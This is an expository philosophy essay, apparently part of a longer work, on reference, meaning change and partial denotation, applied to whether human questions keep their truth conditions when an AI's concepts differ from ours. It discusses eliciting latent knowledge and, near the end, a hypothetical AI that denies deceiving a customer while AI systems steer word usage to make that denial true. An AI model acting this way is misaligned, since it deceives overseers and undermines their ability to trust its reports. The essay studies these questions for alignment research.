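# What Human Questions Mean When an AI's Concepts Diverge from Ours

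## How a question gets its truth conditions and what an ontology shift does to them

People ask AI systems questions in ordinary words, such as whether a patient has an infection, whether a bridge is safe, or whether a program does what its buyer wanted. The system may predict the world using categories that do not match those words. Scientists have been in a similar position several times, when a new theory changed their picture of what exists but they still had the old vocabulary. Philosophers have argued for decades about how such changes affect the truth of earlier statements made in that vocabulary.

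### Sentences, words and questions

The truth conditions of a sentence are the ways the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. They depend on what its words stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States", which is true but becomes false if "John McCain" replaces "Barack Obama". The obvious explanation is that the two names stand for different men. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it stands for reference, or denotation. Predicates fit the same scheme, since "is a Democrat" works like a function that takes a person and returns "true" or "false". The logician Gottlob Frege thought that people can understand sentences they have never met before because they know the parts and how the parts combine.

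Truth conditions also cover cases that have never come up. Suppose, as in an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" then apply to the same animals but mean different things, and only the first would apply to an animal with a heart and no kidneys. Similarly, an AI system's internal category could match a human word in every case anyone has checked and differ from it in the next.

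A question is neither true nor false, but its answers can be either. Many theories start from the idea that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as its answers, where a proposition is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" The proposition that Jimmy Carter was president is the correct answer, and the proposition that Gerald Ford was is a false one. So we can take a question's truth conditions to be those of its direct answers, the replies that answer it completely and do no more. Theorists disagree about which replies count as direct answers (does "someone over three inches tall" answer the question about 1978?), but this matters little for a plain yes-or-no question, which divides the ways the world could be into those that make "yes" true and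 those that make "no" true.

A question's presuppositions are the things that must be true for it to have any true direct answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that there was a meeting. If nobody met, neither "yes" nor "no" is true, and the useful reply is to correct the presupposition by saying that the meeting did not take place.

### World models and ontologies

A world model is the internal model that a person or an AI system uses to predict what will happen. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. AI researchers use the term in several senses, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) tries to define one of them. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera that records the living room and a neural network that turns the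 camera's images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal state. Let α be the camera, f₁ the first part of the network's computation, g the simple function, and φ the function that gives the robot's position on the floor plan from the actual state of the room. Then g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for each state w of the room. To exclude trivial cases, the definition adds that the network has not learned the model if an equally simple function could compute the position from the raw camera image.

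The definition does not require the ability to simulate the effects of actions, so it requires less than prediction usually does. Another limit matters more for questions. Where nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest restricting φ to functions that a person can understand, which in practice often means labels from human raters. A researcher who does this can confirm that a human category is present in a network, but will not find a category for which people have no label.

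A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that the model uses. The word comes from philosophy, where it names the study of being, but computer scientists gave it a more practical meaning. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) quotes Gruber's 1993 definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". The vacuum cleaner's ontology might contain walls, free floor and a position, but nothing about who owns the sofa. People who share an ontology can still disagree about the facts, while a cook and a chemist with different ontologies might agree on when the water will boil.

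The problem with human questions arises if an AI system's predictions depend on distinctions that human words do not mark, or ignore distinctions that those words do mark. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, challenges the usefulness of the notion of ontology for describing artificial minds. But the problem does not require a trained network to contain a tidy inventory of concepts, which nobody should expect to find.

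### When the categories do not match

The overseer is the person or group that asks an AI system questions, grades its answers and relies on them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The overseer thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The AI's model may have no entry for any of these and record only what is at each point in space. This mismatch is harmless because one can go through the points, find the diamond and check which of the human descriptions covers its location. The truth conditions of "Is the diamond in the vault?" stay the same even though the ontologies differ.

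Other mismatches look worse, such as Christiano and colleagues' example of an AI that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread and never represents what any individual believes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a human would not recognise the system's categories as more or less abstract versions of familiar ones. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a simpler example. A person thinks in rigid objects, so "How many objects are in the bag?" makes sense to them. The AI thinks in small parts that can pass continuously from being separate to being parts of a whole. To answer, it needs a map from the states of its own model to the states of the person's model, where the question has its meaning. The post assumes that one intended map exists and examines whether training would find it. But if two maps fit people's past use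 of the words equally well, the system can get different answers depending on which one it applies, without making a mistake either way.

An ontology shift is a change in the answerer's ontology after which the words of the question no longer match the answerer's categories one to one. It can happen when a single system learns better physics, or when a human asks a question and a machine with different categories answers it.

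*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is about goals. An agent whose goal mentions atoms adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which outcomes meet the goal. The paper's construction also works for questions. In a miniature case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc searched for the translation between the cells that best preserved each model's predictions about movement and sight. In the best of ten runs, the new right end mapped to the old right end with certainty, while the new middle cell mapped to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third cell with probability 0.496.

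If we question that agent in the old vocabulary, "Are you at the right end?" keeps its truth conditions, but "Are you in the second cell?" has no settled answer when the agent stands in the middle. The corridor is symmetrical, and nothing in either model gives a reason to prefer one translation of the middle cell over the other. The agent may know exactly where it is, so the figure of one half does not measure ignorance here.

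### Three ways for an answer to go wrong

A strange or evasive answer to an overseer's question could result from any of three failures. Suppose the overseer asks whether flares on two spacecraft eight light-minutes apart went off at the same time.

The system may simply not know, perhaps because one spacecraft's log never arrived. More data would help.

The system may also know the answer and give a false one. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for saying this of a model: it understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. The fault is then in the link between what the system has worked out and what it reports, so better data would not help the overseer.

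Or the question may have no single answer in the system's terms. In relativity, the timing of distant events depends on how the observer moves. Flares that are simultaneous for one observer are about a twentieth of a second apart for another who travels along the line between the ships at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the earth around the sun. Even a system with complete information about the flares cannot honestly answer "yes" or "no" until someone picks an observer. *What is ontology*, a post on LessWrong, uses a similar case, in which an AI that starts from Newtonian mechanics discovers relativity and finds that "simultaneity" is not always meaningful.

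This third failure is easy to mistake for the other two, ignorance and dishonesty. An overseer who takes it for ignorance will collect data that cannot settle the question. One who takes it for dishonesty may penalise a correct reply and so train the system to produce a confident "yes". The three conditions for a false answer do not cover it, since neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously wrong, and Christiano and colleagues set aside border cases and deeply confusing situations.

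The failure is also local, in that a word can fail for some questions and still work for nearly all the ones people ask. Across a room ten metres long, the same two observers would disagree by about three trillionths of a second, which is too little to matter to anyone asking whether two kettles boiled at the same time.

### What became of old scientific terms

The terms that new theories disturbed fall roughly into three groups. "Atom" is a refined term: physicists found that atoms have parts, which the older definition ruled out, but kept using the word for the same things. "Heavier than" is a split term, because "weight" before Newton meant both weight and mass, as Browne (2024) points out in *The pre-Newtonian meaning of the word “weight”*. "Phlogiston", the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, is an abandoned term, because later chemists concluded that no such substance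 exists.

Refinement mostly leaves a question unchanged. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this does not normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. After a split, the answer to the old question may be "yes" on one reading and "no" on another. The question about the flares is an example, because each state of motion has its own relation of simultaneity. After abandonment, a question that assumes the thing exists is like the question about the quorum at a meeting that nobody held.

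### Vagueness, ambiguity and changed beliefs

These problems differ from ordinary vagueness. "Is he bald?" can lack a clear answer even when the asker and the answerer share every category and have counted the hairs, because the word has no sharp boundary, as everyone who uses it knows. The question about the flares has an exact answer under each way of making it precise, but there are many such ways. The two problems can occur together. If the parts in the bag fuse gradually, "object" is vague in the same way as "bald", in addition to any mismatch between the person's model and the machine's.

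The indeterminacy that an ontology shift exposes also differs from ordinary ambiguity, which speakers can resolve by saying what they meant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), someone who knows two people named Boris remarks that Boris likes to party. If a listener asks "Which Boris do you mean?", the speaker can answer. Someone who asked in 1850 whether two distant events happened at the same time could not have clarified the question in this way, because no one yet had the idea that timing depends on the observer's motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* reports a related view from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists can make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory has arrived. So when an AI system asks its overseer "Which of these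 do you mean?", the honest answer may be "neither". Picking one would then be a new decision about what the word means rather than a clarification of the original question.

It can be hard to tell an ontology shift from a change of belief. An astronomer who learns that Jupiter has another moon changes a belief about how many it has, but still uses the word "moon" for the same kind of thing. Copernicus changed what "planet" applied to, adding the earth and removing the sun, which Ptolemy's astronomy had counted as a planet. If an AI models bacteria and the human has only the notion of being sick, but both count the same people as sick, then "Is Alice sick?" keeps its truth conditions, even though the AI has a concept the human lacks. The AI just knows more about Alice.

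In the cases in between, the verdict depends on what determines a word's reference. If each term in a theory gets its reference from its links to all the others, then none of the terms in a theory that is wrong somewhere refer to anything, as Michael Devitt explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998). The same presumably goes for present theories, which later ones will replace. Every correction would then be an ontology shift, which is hard to believe. If reference instead depends on something more local, such as causal contact with the thing, a word can keep referring to that thing even when we are wrong about much of it.

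That leaves two questions for anyone who relies on an AI system's answers. One is whether a question in human words keeps stable truth conditions when the AI's world model differs from the asker's. The other is what an overseer should do when it doesn't, because a word in the question partly fits several things but fits none exactly. *Constituting What Counts*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that people settle which lasting things there are and machines infer the processes those things undergo, so that the system's reasoning remains answerable to what people care about. This gives the human vocabulary priority, but someone would still have to decide what "at the same time" means when applied to the flares.

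## What fixes the reference of a term when the theory changes

Suppose someone in the seventeenth century held up a lump of platinum and asked, "Is this gold?" The standard tests for gold at the time included whether a metal was malleable and whether it dissolved in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, points out that platinum passes both. In the eighteenth century chemists found tests that separate the two metals and concluded that people had been mistaking platinum for gold. Most of us would now answer the old question with "no". Whether that was already the right answer when the person asked depends on what connected the word "gold" to one metal and not to both, and philosophers disagree about that connection.

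### Reference by description

On one account, a term stands for whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. Scientific terms make this awkward, because a theory often introduces several new terms at once and describes each of them by way of the others. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, showed how to avoid the circle, building on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. Write the whole theory as a single sentence, T(F₁, …, Fₙ), in which F₁ to Fₙ are the new terms and people already understand all the other words. Then put a variable in place of each new term. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that some things or other fit the resulting pattern:

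∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

The Carnap sentence adds the naming convention that if anything fits the pattern, then F₁ to Fₙ name things that fit it. Together, the Ramsey and Carnap sentences are logically equivalent to the original theory, but evidence can count against only the Ramsey sentence.

Papineau, following Lewis, defines a single term like this:

F₁ =df (ιx₁)(∃!x₂, …, xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here ι means "the thing such that" and ∃! means "there is exactly one". So F₁ stands for the first member of the one sequence of things that fits the theory. If no sequence fits, or more than one does, F₁ stands for nothing.

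Papineau's example is "atom". Suppose that three assumptions define the word: atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own kind of atom, and atoms of different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. "Atom" then stands for whatever meets all three conditions. The sentence "A molecule of hydrogen gas contains two atoms" means that there are things that meet the three conditions and that a hydrogen molecule contains two of them. The definition does not guarantee that such things exist. Chemists needed experiments to rule out the possibility that matter separates into units that do not match the elements.

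Scientists who give up a theory can go on using its terms with their old meanings, if only to deny that the things it posited exist. So a change of theory does not automatically change what an earlier question meant. To answer it, we look for whatever fits the description the askers had in mind.

Sometimes several things fit a theory's description of what a term names. If the seventeenth-century description of gold came down to the tests, both gold and platinum fitted it. Lewis decided that a theory's terms name nothing in such a case, because any choice among the candidates would be arbitrary. This rule would mean that nobody before the eighteenth century had ever correctly called a ring gold, which is hard to accept. Adding assumptions to the description lowers the risk that several things fit, but raises the risk that nothing does. For theories that nothing fits exactly, Lewis suggested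 that the terms might name whatever comes nearest, if it comes near enough. One can get this result by weakening the theory slightly and letting the weaker version define the terms, but someone still has to decide which assumptions can be dropped.

### When an imprecise definition does harm

Papineau thinks that in most cases we don't have to settle which assumptions define a term. He concedes that nothing in scientific practice marks some assumptions about atoms as part of the word's definition and the rest as further beliefs about atoms, but we can sort them roughly. Some clearly belong to the definition (Papineau calls these T_y, for "yes"), others clearly do not (T_n, for "no"), and for a third group there is no fact of the matter (T_p, for "perhaps").

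Suppose that exactly one thing fits the "yes" assumptions, and that it also fits all the "perhaps" assumptions. Any precise version of the definition will include all the "yes" assumptions, so nothing else can qualify. Any other assumptions it includes will come from the "perhaps" group, so this thing will qualify. The word therefore refers to the same thing under every precise version, and sentences that contain it have definite truth conditions despite the imprecision.

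If no one has settled whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", the term still refers to the same things, because everything that meets the three chemical conditions has a nucleus. The definition matters only for odd questions, such as whether atoms would have to have nuclei in every possible world, and Papineau sees no reason for science to care about those.

The same reasoning applies to two people who define a word differently. They still refer to the same thing if it alone fits each person's minimal definition and it also fits each person's maximal one. This point, which Papineau makes in a footnote, explains how "Is Alice sick?" could keep its truth conditions when the AI system that answers knows about bacteria and the asker does not.

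The imprecision does harm if either half of the supposition fails. Several things may fit the "yes" assumptions, so that only a "perhaps" assumption could narrow them down. Papineau's example is "gene", since molecular biologists have found that several kinds of DNA sequence fit the "yes" assumptions. Or something may fit the "yes" assumptions while nothing fits both those and the "perhaps" assumptions. For example, people used to assume that the shortest path between two points would also obey Euclid's geometry, but physicists found that in physical space it does not. The earlier use of "straight line" doesn't determine whether we should say that physical space has no straight lines or that it has straight lines that aren't Euclidean.

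In both kinds of case, the definition was already loose, but the looseness didn't matter until a discovery was made. So someone who asks a question cannot tell by inspecting their own concepts whether its words are safe from this problem. Papineau suggests testing how a community treats an assumption by asking people what they would say if it turned out false. The assumption is part of the definition if they reply that there would then be no such thing, but not if they reply that they would merely have been wrong about the thing. If they don't know what to say, it belongs with the "perhaps" group.

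Once scientists discover the harm, they have to tighten the definition, and Papineau doubts that any one way of doing so is more correct than another. "Caloric" and "electricity" both began as names for fluids that flow between bodies. Neither heat nor electricity turned out to be a fluid, yet we say that electricity exists and caloric does not. Papineau guesses that scientists who want to continue a tradition keep its word, while those who want to break with it announce that the thing never existed. The two cases may be less alike than this suggests, since electric charge is conserved, as a fluid would be, whereas friction can produce heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing. Such facts could favour keeping one word over the other without requiring it.

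### Reference by causal contact

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that descriptions matter much less than this. Hao divides their account into two parts in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. First, someone introduces a word in the presence of a sample, saying, "Let's call this sort of yellow metal 'gold'." The word then stands for everything with the same inner make-up as the sample, even if the metal later turns out to be green. Second, other speakers learn the word from the first speaker and pass it on, so each use leads back to the sample through a chain of borrowing.

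On this account, the question about the lump of platinum had a definite answer, which was "no". Nearly all the samples that people called gold were gold, so centuries before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, the word referred to the element with atomic number 79. Old questions keep their truth conditions even if the people who asked them held many false beliefs.

This account probably makes reference too stable. If scientists introduce a term for "whatever causes this effect", the term will almost always refer to something, so even "phlogiston" would name something real. The account also has trouble with words such as "neutrino" and "quark", which physicists introduced before they had detected anything to point at, as Papineau notes. Pointing is also imprecise. Norton (2010) observes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that someone who says "cat" and points at an animal could be naming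 cats, furry things, four-legged things or living things in general. The sample belongs to many kinds, and the speaker has to name it as a member of one of them, which philosophers call the qua problem.

Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, makes a similar objection with one of Putnam's own examples. Putnam held that "water" in 1750 already stood for H₂O. But ice and steam are H₂O too, and chemists in 1750 took liquidity to be essential to water. If one of them had asked "Is steam water?", the answer would be "yes" under Putnam's rule, while the chemist's own use of the word suggests "no". We can repair the rule by saying that "water" stood for liquid H₂O, but then two properties fix the reference, and we must again ask which properties count. Kuhn grants that "gold" works almost as the causal theory requires, but thinks this has made the theory look better than it is.

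Putnam did leave some room for descriptions. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was false, but Putnam thought we should give Bohr the benefit of the doubt, since Bohr would have accepted a reasonable correction and later did. Hao complains that Putnam never explains how to tell a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one.

### Hybrid accounts and the range in which a theory works

Stathis Psillos held that causes and descriptions together fix what a term refers to. *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat 2025) reconstructs his view as three conditions for a term to refer to something. First, scientists use the term to pick out the cause of some observed phenomena. Second, the thing fits the core of the theory's explanation of how it causes them. Third, that core describes properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is and that the explanation needs. The first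 condition ties successive theories to the same phenomena, and the other two make it possible for a term to fail to refer.

Galileo used "heaviness" for the cause of falling, which he took to be a quality inside bodies. Newton's gravitational force also explains why bodies fall, but it is a relation between a body and the earth. So on Psillos's account, Galileo's word did not refer to Newton's force. Rivat asks how far out we should look for a referent. It could be a property of stones near the ground, a force between massive bodies, or the curvature of space-time, since each helps make a stone fall.

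For Rivat, a term refers to a thing only if one can specify that thing within the range where the theory makes accurate predictions. Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired charged particles at thin metal foils and saw some bounce back, which showed that each atom has a very small, massive, charged centre. The particles did not have enough energy to reveal anything about what that centre is made of. So for Rivat, "atomic nucleus" in Rutherford's model referred to the compact charge at the centre, and the description of it as a point played no part in fixing the reference.

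Some theories in physics allow scientists to estimate this range before a better theory arrives. Rivat rewrites Newton's law for a body of mass m falling towards the earth, whose mass is M, with extra terms for whatever physics nobody has yet discovered:

m d²r/dt² = −(GMm/r²) (1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here r is the distance from the earth's centre, G is the gravitational constant, r₀ is a short distance at which the law is expected to break down, and the b's are unknown numbers, usually about one in size. If r is a thousand times r₀, the first correction is about one part in a thousand and the second about one in a million. So whatever happens at short distances hardly affects the description of gravity at long ones. This is a reason to expect that "gravity", understood as a relation between distant, slow-moving bodies, will still refer under the next theory.

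This test is attractive for anyone asking questions today because it does not require knowing the next theory. But few ordinary words come with an equation. Rivat expects the method to need looser kinds of limits outside physics, and it isn't obvious what those limits would be for "safe" or "honest".

Hao wants an account that also covers cases where the theory was entirely wrong. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 and explained its properties by a theory that is not accurate over any range, but Hao thinks Priestley still referred to the gas he had isolated. On Hao's account, the description that fixes a term's reference covers what the thing does in an experiment and how to set up that experiment. For example, early physicists believed that electrons always have a definite position and momentum. Quantum mechanics rules this out, since the uncertainties obey Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2. But a cloud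 chamber, in which particles leave visible trails, measures too coarsely for that limit to show, so a description of how electrons behave in such a chamber and how to build one is still true.

Hao argues that the description only helps to attach the word "electron" to the thing and does not become part of its meaning, just as seeing a cat helps someone name it without becoming part of what the name means. This is a reply to the objection that "electron" would then mean something like "electron in a cloud chamber". If Hao is right, a question from 1910 about electrons was about electrons everywhere, and physicists may find that its answer is "no" outside the conditions in which they first observed them.

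### Do words change their meanings together?

Kuhn thought it was a mistake to treat terms separately, as all these accounts more or less do. Students of Newtonian physics learn "force", "mass" and "weight" as a group, together with the laws that connect them. One student may learn what mass is from the second law of motion, by which a body's mass is the force on it divided by its acceleration, and then discover from observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another may learn what mass is from the law of gravity and discover the second law from observation. The two will agree about the mass of everything they weigh.

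Suppose astronomers find that the moon's orbit does not fit the theory. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not Newton's second law, which is built into what the student means by "mass". The second student is in the opposite position. If both laws have to be replaced, Kuhn argues, no one can state the revision in the Newtonian vocabulary. The new theory changes the meanings of the whole group of words, and no translation into the new language preserves the truth or falsity of every old statement. A historian can become bilingual by learning the old language but still cannot translate everything.

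If Kuhn is right, many old questions have no counterpart in the new vocabulary, and an AI system with a sufficiently different world model could not answer some human questions in its own terms. The usual reply, which Norton traces to Israel Scheffler, is that truth depends on what words stand for and not on everything people associate with them. Kuhn once claimed that "earth" partly meant "fixed position" to Copernicus's opponents. But when they asked "Does the earth move?", they and Copernicus were both asking about the thing under their feet, so the question had the same truth conditions for both sides even though they attached different ideas to the word.

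Norton explains why this reply convinces some people and not others. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. We conclude that there are ten coins and ignore the extra gram, because there can't be 10.2 coins. When possible referents are sparse like this, a slightly wrong description still picks out the right one. Mathematical functions are dense, so even a slight change to the definition of one gives you a different function. Norton expects the dispute to continue, because people who believe science describes an independent world will see sparse referents, while people who think theories partly construct their objects will see dense ones. That seems too pessimistic, since whether a word's referent has close rivals can vary from word to word, and we can often check. For example, the earth has no close rival, but the borders of a new state drawn across empty territory,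 another of Norton's examples, have many.

Kuhn's better answer to Scheffler is that reference can change as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurability gives the rule behind this, which is that two kinds in the same classification can overlap only if one includes the other. Copernicus stopped classifying the sun as a planet, so nobody can simply add his classification to Ptolemy's, and "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary.

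But this is less of a problem for questions than it seems. Kuhn accepts that modern chemists can pick out what people in 1750 called water by describing it as closely packed, fast-moving H₂O particles. Similarly, we can say that Ptolemy's "planets" were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars, and that the sun is one of them. The answer to the old question "Is the sun a planet?" is then "yes", although that answer would mislead a schoolchild who asked it today. Kuhn would insist that someone had to learn the old usage before writing the paraphrase, and that some statements, including several of Aristotle's about motion, cannot be paraphrased at all. The first point is surely right, and it means that an answerer needs to know how the asker uses the word, not only what it means in the answerer's own scheme.

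### Discovered or decided?

Even when scientists only refine a term, it is often unclear whether they found out what the word had stood for or chose what it would stand for from then on. These should be the easy cases, since the word keeps roughly the same referent and only the description improves.

Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that people can never rule out having to make such choices. A substance might pass all our tests for gold but give off a new kind of radiation. Our definition does not settle whether it is gold, because it does not cover that possibility, and however many possibilities we add, there will be others we did not think of. Waismann called this the open texture of concepts. Unlike a vague word, a word with open texture may work perfectly until something unexpected turns up.

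Joseph LaPorte took the idea further in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He argued that when scientists announce that they have discovered what a kind really is, they have often made a vague term more precise, and could have made it precise in a different way without being mistaken.

"Atom" is mostly a case of discovery. If the definition included John Dalton's belief that atoms cannot be divided, there are no atoms. But the chemist August Kekulé wrote in 1867 that chemistry would hardly change if atoms turned out to have parts, since they would still be its units. This is the kind of evidence Papineau's test requires, and it suggests that by then at least some chemists did not treat indivisibility as part of the definition. It is less clear whether Dalton did. Either way, questions about how many atoms of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen still made sense.

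The word "jade" covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. According to LaPorte, Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. They could see that it was a different stone, but they came to call it jade anyway. If someone had held up a piece of jadeite a few centuries earlier and asked "Is this jade?", under the causal theory the answer would have been "no", because the samples that fixed the word's reference were nephrite. Later speakers would say "yes". The carvers do not seem to have discovered anything about the word's earlier meaning that required them to include jadeite, so extending the word to it looks like a decision.

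Biologists discovered a great deal about whales, but they also chose which of those facts would determine what the word "fish" covers. Aristotle already knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and English speakers went on calling them fish long after Linnaeus grouped them with the mammals in 1758. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law on the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury found that the law did apply. The jurors weren't necessarily ignorant, since they were right if "fish" meant an animal with fins that lives in the sea. The naturalist couldn't have settled the matter by appealing to ancestry, because the smallest branch of the family tree that contains both sharks and cod also contains whales and humans.

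The clearest and most recent decision came in August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. A draft from earlier that month lacked this condition and would have given the solar system twelve planets, including Pluto. Astronomers learned nothing new about Pluto between the draft and the vote.

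In 1990, everybody said the sun had nine planets, but whether that was correct depends on what "planet" meant then. By the 2006 definition, there were eight. If a planet only had to be round and orbit the sun, there were more than nine, because Ceres and several bodies not yet discovered would count. Nine is correct only if "planet" meant something like "body on the accepted list". "Is Mars a planet?" has the same answer on all of these readings. A decision about what a word means can therefore change the answer to one question without changing the answer to a closely related one, and asking only whether the word's meaning was stable would hide this.

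### Can later usage settle an earlier question?

If speakers often decide, what happens to questions that people asked before the decision? Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, illustrates the problem with a version of a story that the philosopher Mark Wilson invented in 1982. On a remote island the only things that fly are birds. The islanders apply the word "ave" to birds, and they believe both that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. One day an islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands and proves to be a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first come across the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said that it was not an ave, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that other things can fly too. In both cases he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

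The islanders' usage up to that day does not favour either meaning, and the choice between them depends on where Edwin happened to see the aeroplane first. Jackman proposes that the later usage helps to fix what the word meant all along, a view known as temporal externalism. We already accept that past speakers and present experts help to determine what our words mean, because we take ourselves to share a practice that extends through time. Jackman sees no good reason to treat that practice as ending at the moment of speaking.

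The naming of zebras is a real example of this. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species, including the Zimbabwean animals, which lack the striped feet of the Kenyan ones. So on Jackman's view, the truth of "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, depended partly on the route later explorers took.

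In the 1920s prospectors found large deposits of platinum in South Africa. Jackman suggests that if that metal had come into circulation before chemists could tell it from gold, people might now speak of two kinds of gold, as they speak of two kinds of jade. For Jackman, the answer to the seventeenth-century question about the lump of platinum is still "no", but later events made it so.

Jackman denies that this is causation running backwards in time, though it sounds that way to many people. He compares it to a prediction in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election, which the 1996 vote made true without changing anything in 1995. The comparison helps only partly, because everyone in 1995 knew what the prediction claimed and had to wait only to learn whether it was true. In the zebra case, what the speakers were claiming was not settled until later.

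Jackman also holds that later usage can settle a word's meaning only among meanings that preserve enough of what speakers already firmly believed and how they already applied the word. A community that suddenly began to call teapots "aves" would have given the word a new meaning. Later speakers can still be wrong. If they define gold by a chemical test but call some platinum in a vault gold without testing it, they are mistaken.

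The more serious difficulty is that the main evidence for the view is weak. We naturally describe our predecessors as having meant what we mean, and Edwin feels that he has always meant the same thing. But Edwin would feel this however the word's use had developed, so his feeling is not evidence of which meaning it had before the aeroplane came. Perhaps the earlier meaning was unsettled and later speakers made it more definite, which is close to Hartry Field's idea of partial denotation. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) replies that critics who appeal to ordinary practice confuse how people actually report each other's thoughts with people's general beliefs about such reports. He may be right, but a way of reporting thoughts can be convenient and still be inaccurate.

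The two views differ mainly in how they judge old answers in hindsight. Jackman accepts that if the future is open, it was not yet settled in 1820 what "Grant's zebra" meant. So even on Jackman's view, nobody in 1820 could have given an answer that was already settled as true. Looking back, Jackman would count an answer from 1820 as true or false according to the meaning that was eventually adopted, while someone who thinks the old meaning was unsettled would count it as neither.

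This difference could matter if AI systems come to shape how people use words. The following example is an inference from Jackman's view, not an argument Jackman makes. People who repeatedly give others false impressions that benefit themselves usually intend to deceive them. An AI system might produce the same pattern without a clear intention, much as an aeroplane flies without being alive. Suppose an overseer asks such a system whether it deceived a customer, and it answers "no". Over the following years, AI systems write a large share of what people read and reserve "deceive" for cases with a clear intention, and people adopt that usage. If temporal externalism is correct, and this was one of the meanings open to the word from the start, then the system's answer was true all along. AI systems would have helped make it true without changing how the customer was treated.

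They would not need to argue for the narrower meaning. Edwin's verdict depended on whether he first saw the aeroplane in the air or on the ground, and a system that chooses which examples people meet first could similarly influence how they apply "deceive".

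## Split terms and partial denotation

### "Heavier than" before Newton

Is an object with a mass of 30 kilograms on the Moon heavier than one with a mass of 10 kilograms on Earth? The object on the Moon has three times the mass. But gravity there is about one-sixth as strong as on Earth, so its weight, the force with which gravity pulls on it, is about 49 newtons (a unit of force), while the object on Earth weighs about 98 newtons. The answer is "yes" if "heavier" means having more mass and "no" if it means having more weight.

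Nobody before Newton could have said whether "heavier" meant greater mass or greater weight. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, points out that people had not yet distinguished the two, and that they used the word almost entirely for things on the surface of the earth, where mass and weight go together almost perfectly. Some habits favoured one reading or the other. A pan balance compares masses, since gravity is equally strong on both sides, while the effort of lifting something depends on its weight. Field thinks such hints were probably about equally strong in each direction.

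Field concludes that the old word "sort of stood for" each of the two relations without determinately standing for either. This is partial denotation, and the two relations are the word's candidate referents. If the word had stood for nothing, nobody before Newton would have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe. Field also sees no third relation that would do better. If the word had meant "greater in both mass and weight", for example, neither of our two objects would be heavier than the other, and they would not be equally heavy either, which a trader in 1600 would have found absurd.

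Most questions about which of two things is heavier still have answers. If the object on the Moon has a mass of 80 kilograms, it weighs about 130 newtons, so on both readings it is heavier than the object on Earth, and "yes" is determinately true. If it has a mass of 5 kilograms, the answer is "no" on both readings. The readings give different answers only for masses between 10 kilograms and about 61, above which the object on the Moon also weighs more than the one on Earth.

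### Newton's "mass"

Newton separated mass from weight, but "mass" later split as well. Field introduced partial denotation to deal with this case, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In special relativity there are two quantities that one could call a body's mass. Its proper mass, m, stays the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass, M, grows with the body's speed v, where c is the speed of light:

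M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

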